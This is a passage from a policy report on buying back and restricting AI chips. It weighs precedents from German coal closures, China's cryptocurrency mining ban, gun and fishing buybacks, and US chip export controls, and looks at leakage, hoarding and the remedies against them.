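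Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen estimate that the first five auctions could save about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if Germany's current mix of power sources replaces the lost coal power. That is just over €2 a tonne, compared with an average emissions allowance price of €81 in 2022. This assumes that the plants would otherwise have kept running and that the government cancels the allowances.

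The world coal market has no fixed total like the EU's. If Germany burns less imported hard coal, the world price falls slightly and other countries may burn more. Srivastav and Zaehringer point out that lignite hardly has this problem, because nobody ships it far.

### Harstad's case for buying the coal itself

The economist Bård Harstad argued in *Buy Coal!* (2012) that countries worried about the climate should buy foreign coal deposits and leave them in the ground. He assumes that a group of countries wants lower emissions while other countries do nothing.

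The first premise is that all countries trade fuel at one world price. Outsiders therefore undo part of any cut the group makes. If the group burns less, the price falls and outsiders burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and outsiders mine more.

The second premise is that some deposits cost more to mine than others. Suppose the world price is $100 a tonne. A mine that produces coal for $40 a tonne makes a $60 profit on each tonne, while one that produces it for $95 makes only $5. The owner of the expensive deposit should be willing to sell the right to mine it for a little over $5 a tonne. Coal from either mine does the same harm to the climate. If the group values avoiding that harm at $50 a tonne, it gains almost $45 a tonne by buying the expensive deposit.

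Harstad also assumes that governments or companies can sell mining rights to foreign buyers, who can then leave the fuel in the ground.

The group should therefore buy the deposits that are only just worth mining. Outsiders are then left with deposits cheap enough to mine at any likely price and deposits too expensive to mine, so a moderate change in the world price no longer changes how much they produce. The group can mine less of its own coal without outsiders making up the difference. The world price rises, and consumers everywhere burn less, including those in countries with no climate policy. In Harstad's model, this produces the best outcome for the world as a whole.

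Adverse selection works in the buyers' favour here, because the best deposits to buy are the least profitable ones that somebody would otherwise have mined. But it is hard to tell a deposit that costs $95 a tonne to mine from one that costs $105 and would have stayed in the ground without any payment. The owner of the second has every reason to claim that it costs $95.

The last assumption is the weakest, because a foreign government could take back the rights or license a new mine next to the protected one, and the buyers would have little recourse. The group also has to raise the money. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half the oil's expected value. It had collected around $13 million by 2013, when it gave up the plan.

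Harstad's argument applies better to coal than to AI accelerators, because nobody can make new coal deposits, while chip factories can make more accelerators and would have more reason to do so if a buyback raised the price.

### An early closure that Indonesia dropped

The Asian Development Bank tried to use cheap finance to close Cirebon-1, a 660 MW coal plant in West Java, early. The plant had opened in 2012 and had a contract to sell electricity to Indonesia's state power company until 2042. In 2022 the bank and the plant's owners announced a plan to refinance it with about $250 million to $300 million. Lower interest costs would let the owners earn their return sooner, so the plant could close sooner. In late 2023 the parties agreed on a closing date of December 2035, almost seven years before the contract was due to end.

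In December 2025 Indonesia's government dropped the plan to close Cirebon-1 early. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, said that the plant still had a long technical life and used relatively efficient technology, and that the government would look for an older one instead. Both reasons are sensible for a country that needs electricity, but closing an older plant would achieve less because it would have fewer years left to run.

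### American plants that could not retire

In the United States, the federal government has been keeping plants open that their owners wanted to close. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used an emergency power in the Federal Power Act to stop Consumers Energy from closing the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before its retirement date. The department said the region risked running short of electricity. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department renewed this one in August and November. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the orders in court. Consumers Energy reported a net cost of $80 million for roughly the first four months, which customers across the regional grid must cover.

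In December 2025 the department issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. One of them, Craig Unit 1 in Colorado, had broken down less than two weeks before it was due to retire, and the order meant its owners had to repair it.

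## Where did the machines go when cryptocurrency mining was banned?

When a government bans cryptocurrency mining, owners can ship their machines abroad, unlike the owner of a coal plant ordered to close. This is possible because a mining machine is a box of chips that needs only electricity and an internet connection. Of the four precedents, mining has the hardware most similar to AI's.

China was the world's largest mining country when it banned mining in 2021, and it paid the machines' owners nothing. The global mining rate fell by more than a third in June and had almost recovered by December, as miners moved abroad, bought new machines or carried on in secret. By mid-2026 China again had about 12% of the world's Bitcoin mining.

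### What mining machines do

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users share one public record of every transaction. Miners around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions by using computers to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. Guessing is the only way to solve the puzzle, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses its machines make each second. Miners call this rate the hashrate and measure it in exahashes per second (1 EH/s is 10¹⁸ guesses a second).

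Anyone can estimate the network's hashrate, its total computing speed, from the difficulty of the puzzle and how fast miners solve it. The hashrate drops when owners switch machines off and rises when they switch them back on, so it shows roughly how much equipment is running, though not where. The same hashrate can come from different numbers of machines, because one new machine can do the work of several old ones.

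Bitcoin miners use chips that can only solve Bitcoin's puzzle. The puzzle for Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, suited graphics cards, which people also buy to play video games.

### China's ban and the recovery

On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council promised to crack down on cryptocurrency mining. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) reports that the four provinces with about 90% of Chinese mining had all issued orders against it by 18 June. Yunnan threatened to cut off miners' power, and Sichuan told electricity companies to stop supplying them immediately. In September the central government asked local officials to look for abnormal electricity use, call in miners' loans and end their tax breaks (Fortune, 2021). The provincial orders closed mining sites, but the owners kept their machines.

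*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an article for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that the global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. The Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the low point as 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December the rate was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

| Share of global Bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
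|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38% to over 50% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Rauchs thinks China's share of the global hash rate just before the ban was about 38%, the same as the fall in the global rate, while George and colleagues put it above half. The share had been 76% in September 2019.

### Where the machines were shipped

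George and colleagues traced the equipment through customs records. After the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30% compared with exports of similar computer products. Most of the increase went to the United States, at about $34 million a month, where it went to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

Customs records give the value of a shipment but not whether the machines in it are new or used. American imports of mining machines also rose from countries other than China, and the increase peaked several months after the ban. George and colleagues infer that American miners were expanding, and that the shipments were not just idle machines being cleared out of China. Some used machines certainly left China. Fred Thiel, who ran the American mining company Marathon Digital, told The Information that Chinese miners were selling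 equipment second-hand or moving it to places like Kazakhstan.

Electricity use is a better measure of how much mining moved. George and colleagues compared Chinese mining provinces and American mining states with places with little mining, before and after May 2021. Monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of the four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 in each of five American states. On those figures, growth in the United States offset 31% of the Chinese reduction over two years, a leakage (l) of about 0.3.

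The estimate is rough. Analysing each country separately, the study found a smaller fall in China, of 1,170 gigawatt-hours per province, and almost the same rise in the United States as in the original estimate, which would put leakage at about 44%. It also found no significant change in electricity use in other mining countries, which is hard to reconcile with the doubling of Kazakhstan's share.

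Still, the ban seems to have had a larger effect than the quick recovery of the hashrate suggests. Newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity, so the hashrate can return to its old level while power use stays lower. Within eight months, world mining was larger than before the ban, but the network was growing fast and would probably have been larger still without the ban.

### Miners who stayed and hid

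Most miners join a pool, which combines the machines of many owners and shares out the winnings. The pool receives each miner's internet address. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools convert these addresses into totals for each country and share them with the researchers. The sample covers 32% to 38% of the network, and the researchers assume that the rest is spread across countries in the same proportions.

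A miner who connects through a proxy server or virtual private network appears to be wherever that server is. In August 2021 the pools' figures placed 4.7% of world mining in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, although the Cambridge researchers know of no significant mining in either country. Miners normally avoid distant servers because a slow connection can make them lose a block they would otherwise have won, but after a ban, being found is the worse outcome.

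The same figures show no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners never stopped, hid behind foreign servers during the summer, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Even if all of the roughly 11 EH/s recorded in Ireland and Germany in August was really in China, it would explain only about a third of September's jump, so other hidden miners must have been recorded elsewhere or have restarted that month.

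Between August 2021 and January 2022, world hashrate rose by about 67 EH/s. According to the Cambridge figures, it rose by about 40 EH/s in China and 28 EH/s in the United States. If many of the Chinese machines had been running under foreign addresses in August, China's real growth was smaller and growth abroad was larger. Either way, a large part of the capacity that seemed to have left China was still there or soon returned.

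Some machines may have stayed hidden in Sichuan, the only one of the four provinces where George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use. They suggest that miners there could draw power from small dams outside the main grid, and that officials were slow to enforce the ban. Searching for abnormal electricity use can also miss miners. Fortune noted that those in the eastern province of Jiangsu had been using about 0.01% of the province's electricity.

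### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

The Cambridge series for China ends in January 2022. Hashrate Index, run by the mining-services company Luxor, publishes newer estimates based on pool data, machine sales and the software installed on the machines (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that Hashrate Index put China's share of world mining at 14% in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia. The research firm CryptoQuant put the share at 15% to 20%, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025).

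Much of this mining seems to be in Xinjiang, a thinly populated region in China's far west. Tolerating it suited power producers and local governments. Xinjiang generates more electricity than it can send to the rest of the country, so miners bought power that producers could not otherwise sell. Local governments short of money had built too many data centres, and a source at a machine maker told Reuters that this surplus had helped mining recover.

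The machine makers also gained, because China banned mining but still allowed companies to make and sell the machines. Canaan, the second-largest maker, earned 30% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025.

In December 2025 officials inspected mines in Xinjiang. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reported industry claims that up to 100 EH/s, or at least 400,000 machines, was going offline. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) estimated the lasting loss at around 20 EH/s. American miners had cut their power use during a cold snap the same weekend, and most pools, including those with Chinese origins, recovered within days. Some Xinjiang miners may have switched off only until the inspectors left. TheEnergyMag suggests that officials had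 tolerated remote mines while operators kept quiet, and that boasting about the mines on social media may have prompted the inspections.

The smaller estimate fits the later figures better. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), a quarterly report for Hashrate Index, put China's hashrate at 125 EH/s at the start of 2026, down 20 EH/s from the previous quarter. Philpot's third-quarter update put it at 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the world total. That is nearly the hashrate of the entire Bitcoin network in August 2021, though from far fewer machines.

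Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. A specialist quoted by Philpot says that the state runs most Venezuelan mines on power the grid cannot use, and that the ban targets private miners who draw on the household supply.

### Kazakhstan took the machines in, then restricted them

Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang, and its share of world mining more than doubled between April and August 2021. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October. Power cuts then repeatedly forced miners to stop, and a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest stopped them again in January 2022. The government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered mines. It later rationed miners' electricity and required them to sell coins through the state-backed financial centre in Astana.

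By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s of hashrate, and its share of world mining had fallen from 18% to under 2%. Because new machines are much faster than those of 2021, the number of machines running there has probably fallen by far more than the hashrate. World hashrate grew almost eightfold between August 2021 and mid-2026, so Kazakhstan's restrictions mainly changed where miners put their equipment. That may change again, since the government has signed a decree that offers miners tax exemptions.

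Falling prices have recently shrunk the network more than any government has. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and by the third quarter the global hashrate was 12% below its peak. Owners switched off older machines that no longer earned enough to cover their electricity. Most of those machines still exist, and their owners could restart them if the price recovered.

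### Ethereum's change of September 2022

Miners can escape a national ban by moving abroad, but Ethereum's miners had nowhere to go when Ethereum stopped using mining altogether on 15 September 2022. It began choosing who adds each batch of transactions from among people who pledge coins as security, which takes about 99.95% less energy. Graphics cards everywhere lost their most profitable use at once. A blog post, *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), roughly estimates that 20 million cards were mining Ethereum before the change, without giving a source.

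Some owners switched to smaller coins that graphics cards could still mine, such as Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin. George and colleagues found that the combined hashrate of these coins jumped by about 30% of Ethereum's former hashrate. That figure includes Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mostly mine with specialised machines. Without them, it is about 22%. Coins also use different puzzles, so neither percentage is the exact share of cards that switched.

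Small coins were a poor alternative. Each pays out roughly the same total however many cards are mining it, so every new arrival reduced everyone's income. Tom's Hardware reported the result under the headline *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge*.

George and colleagues also estimate that Ethereum's change cut American electricity use by at least 6.8 gigawatts, which would be about 60 million megawatt-hours over a year. That is more than twice the 23 million that the blog post gives for Ethereum mining worldwide. Something else probably contributed to the drop in September 2022, so the hashrates of other coins are better evidence of what miners did.

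Many other cards went up for sale, often before Ethereum stopped using mining. Its developers had planned the change for years, and PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reports that miners mostly stopped buying new cards beforehand, while some sold their old ones. Hashrate Index found that the prices of three popular Nvidia cards, the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090, fell by 60% or 61% between August 2021 and August 2022. Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’* reports that sellers in China saw prices plunge in the last two months before the change. Collapsing cryptocurrency prices and the easing of the pandemic's chip shortage also pushed card prices down.

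The cards still worked, and gamers could buy them cheaply. A buyback at that moment could have collected millions of cards at less than half their earlier price, but just as their owners were abandoning the mining it was meant to stop.

### From mining to AI

Several mining companies have moved into AI, but they have mostly reused their sites and experience rather than their old machines. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto. It was renting out graphics chips for other work well before Ethereum ended mining, and it grew into one of the largest AI cloud companies by buying new data-centre chips from Nvidia. Gaming cards are a poor substitute for those chips because they have less memory (8 gigabytes in an RTX 3070, a tenth of what an H100 has) and lack the fast links that let thousands of chips train one model.

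Bitcoin miners have even less reusable hardware, since their chips cannot run AI. Their valuable assets are land, buildings and connections to the electricity grid. Philpot reports that listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and that some should earn most of their 2026 revenue from it. The miner Hut 8 leased a site to the AI cloud company Fluidstack in a $7 billion deal, and the miner Core Scientific has been building an AI data centre in Texas for CoreWeave.

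A scheme that removed the chips but not the sites would therefore leave owners with their buildings and large grid connections, which take longest to build. Those owners would be well placed to buy new chips.

### Mining machines and accelerators compared

A Bitcoin machine has one use, so an owner whose government bans mining can only move it, hide it, sell it to someone who will move or hide it, or scrap it. If the government pays no compensation, scrapping is the worst of these choices. If a government banned only the training of large AI models, owners of accelerators could use the same chips to run already trained models or recommender systems, much as Ethereum miners turned to other coins. This work would pay far better than those coins did, so owners would have less reason to move the chips. However, inspectors would need to know what each chip was computing, which is harder to check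 than whether a mine is running.

Accelerators are also harder to move in bulk than mining machines. George and colleagues note that miners often install their machines in containers that they can relocate quickly, while AI data centres depend on advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections. But a ban in one place may shift the computing abroad before any chips leave, because customers can send AI work to data centres in other countries. Owners can also take the chips out and sell them, and smugglers already carry AI chips across borders.

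Some kinds of AI would be harder to hide than mining. Each mining machine works independently, so miners could scatter them among small dams. The chips that train a large model have to stay together, but finished models can run on much smaller groups of chips, so an owner could spread that work over many small sites.

Governments would have less information about AI accelerators than they had about mining machines. The Bitcoin network's total computing power is public, so researchers could see within weeks that world mining had fallen by 38% and then watch it recover. AI has no such public total, so if a country banned the use of accelerators and half of them kept running in secret or abroad, no public figure would show it.

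These cases don't show how payment would have changed the outcome, because neither China nor Kazakhstan bought miners' machines and nobody compensated Ethereum's miners. A buyback would have had to pay owners more than they could get by selling their used machines in Texas or Kazakhstan, or by mining with cheap power in Sichuan. Owners of old machines with expensive electricity would probably have accepted a modest sum. Owners with the newest machines or the cheapest power had the most reason to refuse, and they accounted for more of the computing.

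## Would owners hoard if they saw a restriction coming?

Many owners who see a restriction coming buy more before it takes effect. American and Canadian gun buyers did so before planned bans, and Chinese technology companies have ordered billions of dollars' worth of AI chips ahead of American controls. The companies received only part of their orders, because Nvidia could not make enough chips or the American government stopped the shipments. China's cryptocurrency miners had only weeks between the first threat of a ban and the closure of their sites, but most owners get longer.

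Owners who see a restriction or a payment coming can respond in three ways:

- **Buying before a ban.** People buy while they still can, expecting to keep the equipment or resell it at a higher price. In the formula for net removal, this raises h.
- **Buying in order to be paid.** People buy equipment partly so that they can surrender it. The government pays for it but removes nothing, because nobody would have bought it without the scheme.
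- **Hiding.** People conceal what they already have, so the equipment never enters G.

### Two models of an expected payment

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, asked how boat owners behave if they expect a buyback, and concluded that owners invest more today. A simplified version of the argument starts with a boat that costs c and would earn profits worth v in today's money. Without a buyback, an owner orders the boat only if v is at least c. Now suppose owners think that, with probability p, the government will later pay b for the boat, at a time when its remaining profits would be worth only w. If β converts money at that later date into today's money, the boat is worth ordering when

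v + βp(b − w) ≥ c

Suppose a boat costs $1 million and would earn $900,000, so nobody would normally order it. Owners see a 75% chance that the government will pay $500,000 for it when its remaining profits are worth $300,000, and β is 0.8. The expected buyback adds 0.8 × 0.75 × $200,000, or $120,000, which raises the boat's value to $1.02 million, so someone orders it. If the buyback happens, the government pays $500,000 to remove a boat that was built only because owners expected the buyback.

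The result holds only if owners are free to add boats before the scheme opens and late purchases qualify for payment. The offer must also exceed what the boat is worth to its owner at the time, and boats must be hard to sell for other uses. Otherwise owners would sell surplus boats out of fishing without a buyback, and the government would have little reason to buy them.

Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, analysed the guaranteed resale price that a buyback gives gun owners. An owner who sells next year can take the market price or the buyback payment, whichever is higher. Suppose a $120 pistol has an even chance of being worth $80 after a year or, if it breaks, $10. Its expected resale value is $45, so a year's ownership costs $75. A standing $50 buyback raises the expected resale value to $65, the average of $80 and $50. A year's ownership then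 costs $55, so more people buy.

This argument assumes that buyers trust the offer to be there when they want to sell, that new guns qualify, that the offer sometimes beats the market price, and that dealers can supply more guns at roughly the same price. The last assumption is reasonable for a city, which can draw on a whole country's supply of cheap guns. It fits AI chips poorly, because factories cannot make them fast enough to meet demand.

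A US federal agency made a cruder version of the argument in 1974, when it refused to fund a police gun buyback. It reasoned that if people could buy a gun for less than $50, they would do so and hand it in for $50.

The closest real test comes from Colombia, where the government and the FARC rebels announced in May 2014 that farmers who gave up growing coca would receive help. *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (Prem, Vargas and Mejía, 2023) found that the announcement led farmers to plant more coca. According to United Nations surveys, the area under coca rose from about 48,000 hectares in 2013 to about 171,000 in 2017. The promised help cannot explain the whole increase, since Colombia also stopped spraying coca from the air in 2015.

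### What gun buyers did

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in September 1994, after a long public debate, but let people keep the ones they already owned. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) reports that makers of the main banned models produced about 204,000 guns that year, up from an average of 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993. Prices rose by 50% or more during the debate, then fell almost to their old level once the ban took effect. Dealers and collectors who had bought to resell were disappointed, but the extra 112,000 or so guns stayed in circulation.

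Americans also rushed to buy guns before a proposed ban that never passed. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, President Obama called for a new assault weapons ban. The FBI ran about 2.8 million background checks that month, up from 1.9 million a year earlier. Checks are a rough guide to sales, because one check can cover several guns and some states use them for permits. Levine and McKnight (2017), in *Firearms and Accidental Deaths*, estimated that Americans bought about 3 million more guns than usual in the months after the shooting. The Senate rejected the ban in April 2013, so the proposal only added to the number of guns people owned.

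Canada announced a freeze on handgun sales on 30 May 2022, and shops reported a rush of buyers before it took effect on 21 October. Statistics Canada recorded C$26.4 million of handgun imports in the first half of 2022, 52% more than a year earlier, but five of those six months came before the announcement. The government evidently thought the rush was real, because it banned commercial handgun imports through a separate regulation from 19 August, two months before the freeze took effect.

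None of these laws offered compensation, so the American and Canadian evidence on buying before a ban gives little idea of how many more people would buy if they also expected the government to pay them.

### What Chinese chip buyers did

Chinese companies had little chance to prepare for the first American controls on AI chips. In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, then released general rules on 7 October, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

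Nvidia responded with the A800, a modified chip that complied with the rules, and buyers expected the US government to restrict it too. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024.

BIS announced the expected restriction in October 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives 17 November as the effective date, which would have left a month for deliveries. But Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied the restrictions to its chips immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel orders worth about $5 billion. Some companies had already stockpiled chips. Tencent's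 president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the company had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips, enough to develop at least a couple more generations of its main model.

The same thing happened with the H20, which Nvidia sold in China after the 2023 rules. The technology news site The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for those as well. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ending 27 April show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the restriction and $2.5 billion that it could not ship. Fear of new rules was only one reason for the orders, and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had also increased demand.

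Buyers also stocked up on components. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, ahead of expected American limits. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from that memory in the first half of the year. The United States imposed the limits in December.

Orders overstate how many chips buyers acquire, most obviously in late 2026. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders from those three companies for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a workstation product that Nvidia may still sell to China. Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million cards. One source said that Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027, and another said that it might supply only 5% to 10% of what its partners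 had requested. Customers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they want, so the $35 billion may overstate even what they hoped to buy.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, but the Senate had not acted on it by November. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report of 12 November, describes how some Chinese companies asked foreign data centres to reserve capacity when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made action seem more likely. A large cloud provider discussed doing the same, and traders inside China began stockpiling restricted chips. The report relies on a few anonymous sources and gives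 no quantities.

BIS acted days later, using its existing powers. It filed the rule on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Their Chinese customers cannot store rented computing, but they could bring training runs forward into those 90 days and keep the finished models.

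Chip prices rose inside China and fell outside it. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000 at the factory. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports that its price in Shenzhen rose from 5.5–7 million yuan in April 2026 to more than 17 million on 10 October. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese article relaying South China Morning Post reporting, says sellers were asking about $3 million by early December, and that B300 rental prices in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November.

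Elsewhere in Asia, data-centre operators who had bought chips to rent to Chinese customers tried to sell them. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports from CNBC's interviews that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the rule. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that banks have put loans for some of these data centres on hold. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that a B300 rental index fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The price had started to slip during October, so the rule may explain only part of the fall.

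A restriction can therefore lead people who expect to lose access to hoard chips, and people who expect to lose customers to sell them off. Most of the B300s on offer will presumably go to buyers in the United States and elsewhere who can still use them. A government that wanted to buy chips cheaply would have done best to approach the Asian operators, though it would have had to move within weeks.

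### How hoarding chips differs from hoarding guns

A rifle bought in 1994 still works, but a chip usually loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones appear. Suppose a speculator buys a chip for $40,000 and stores it for a year, at a cost of $2,000 in interest. If no restriction comes, the chip will then be worth $25,000. If the speculator thinks a restriction is 20% likely, the chip would have to be worth $110,000 under the restriction for storage to break even. At 50%, $59,000 would be enough.

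The figures are invented, but price rises of that size have happened. B300 servers in Shenzhen cost at least 2.4 times as much in October 2026 as in April. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with old A100s had tripled in price by June. Old chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them, so the tighter the expected restriction on new chips, the less a hoarder needs to worry about depreciation.

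Most owners would run the chips while they waited, because that earns money and storing them does not. This would make hoarding hard to tell from ordinary growth. Electricity and cooling would limit how many chips they could run, and any extra chips would earn nothing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, puts the number of H200 chips stored there at about 600,000, roughly 3% of all the AI capacity sold by the end of 2025. These chips are waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, so they are not a hoard in the sense used here, but they show that storage on that scale is possible. Running them all would take about 420 megawatts for the chips alone.

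Supply matters even more. American gun makers more than doubled their output of banned models within a year, whereas chip factories are already running close to their limits and take years to expand. A worldwide rush to buy would at first raise prices and change who got the chips, but would barely change how many existed. One country's buyers can hoard by outbidding everyone else, so world totals could hide large national increases. If the rush lasted several years, the high prices would pay for new factories and the world total would grow too.

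Higher prices would also make owners keep chips they would otherwise have scrapped, and would make the buyback more expensive. A government that offered market value after a rush like the one in China might pay two or three times what the same chips would have cost six months earlier, even if h were close to zero.

### Remedies

Five remedies come up in discussions of buybacks. Each works better against some responses than others.

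| Remedy | Buying before a ban | Buying in order to be paid | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date set before the announcement | No effect unless the ban covers late purchases | Stops it | May increase it |
| Surprise | Stops it | Stops it | Leaves less time for it |
| Registration first | May start a rush | Makes purchase dates easier to check | Makes it harder |
| Falling price | No effect | Makes it less profitable | Little effect |
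| Promise never to repeat | No effect | Stops buying for later rounds, if owners believe it | Little effect |

If the government pays only for equipment bought before a cutoff date that has already passed, nobody can profit by buying more. The Pacific groundfish fishery's control date for catches worked on the same principle. If payment depends on use, the cutoff has to apply to usage records too, because owners could otherwise run pointless calculations to increase their payment.

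A cutoff date is harder to set for chips than for fishing boats because computing capacity grows so quickly. If it doubles or triples in a year, chips bought in that year make up half to two thirds of the total. A cutoff one year before the scheme opened would therefore exclude at least half of the world's computing power, including nearly all the newest chips. A cutoff a few weeks before the announcement would exclude far less, but owners who had guessed what was coming would already have bought extra chips.

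US law may also make it hard to deny payment for chips bought after the cutoff. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, in that case a farmer's raisins, just as it must for land. If the government forced owners to hand over those chips, it would probably owe them compensation anyway. Denying payment would be legally safer if surrender were voluntary.

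New Zealand's government came close to imposing its 2019 gun ban by surprise. It announced the ban six days after the Christchurch attack, and the same afternoon it reclassified the guns by order so that most licence holders could no longer buy them. In October 2023, BIS applied its chip rules at once, which also stopped deliveries that buyers had been counting on. In both cases officials already had the necessary legal powers.

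In most democracies, the legislature must vote to fund a buyback, and the public debate would warn owners that it was coming. The American bill on remote access had been before the Senate for about ten months when Chinese companies began trying to reserve capacity. Germany took two years to get from a coal commission to a coal law. Ordinary purchases would also continue during the debate. At the growth Epoch AI expects for 2026, owners would add roughly 10 to 20 million H100-equivalents in six months even without hoarding. A legislature can backdate the buyback's cutoff to the day the bill first appeared, which protects the budget but does not stop people from buying.

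Governments also change their minds, and some buyers will have rushed to buy for nothing. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

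If a government registers chips before it restricts them, it can check owners' claims about purchase dates and notice when chips go missing. Nvidia and the other designers have sales records for the hyperscalers' chips, which make up most of the stock. But a register would be least complete where hiding is most likely. The Caijing article follows a trader who spent two months looking for B300 servers around Shenzhen without closing a sale. At a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, he found forty or fifty people, all of them middlemen. Sellers use chains of brokers to protect themselves, and the final buyers use all kinds of company names, so the original sales record may not help find the server.

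Registration would also warn owners of AI chips that a restriction might follow, and some would buy or hide chips before the register opened. Governments could reduce this by introducing the register for another purpose, such as enforcing export controls, as long as they had not already decided on a buyback. If owners found out that the government had secretly planned one, they would be less willing to register anything again.

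Germany's coal auctions used a falling price to stop owners from holding out for more. For this to work, the price has to fall by more than an owner earns by waiting. At $7.19 an hour, a B300 rented out around the clock brings in about $63,000 a year before electricity and other costs, so an offer that fell by a few thousand dollars a year would not persuade its owner to sell early. A buyer committed to a steep fall also can't correct a first offer that was too low. *Fisheries Buybacks* suggests raising the offer in that case, but, as with Taiwan's boats, that rewards owners who wait.

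Most gun buybacks are brief, which Reuter and Mouzos attribute partly to incentives. Cities often run another one later anyway. British Columbia did the same with salmon boats, and Australia is now doing so with guns. Economists call this a time consistency problem. A government wants owners to believe that it will never pay again, but once there is too much equipment, paying again looks like the best option, and owners can foresee that.

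The problem would be worse with chips, because ordinary purchases could undo a buyback within months, and a government that wanted a smaller stock would soon be tempted to run a second one. A promise not to do so would be more believable if the government also limited new purchases, because it would then have less reason to pay again. Even that may not be enough. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues concluded that combining buybacks with tradable individual catch quotas, which control fishing more strongly than limits on the number of boats, could not be relied on to remove the problem entirely.

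## What would it cost to buy accelerators from their owners?

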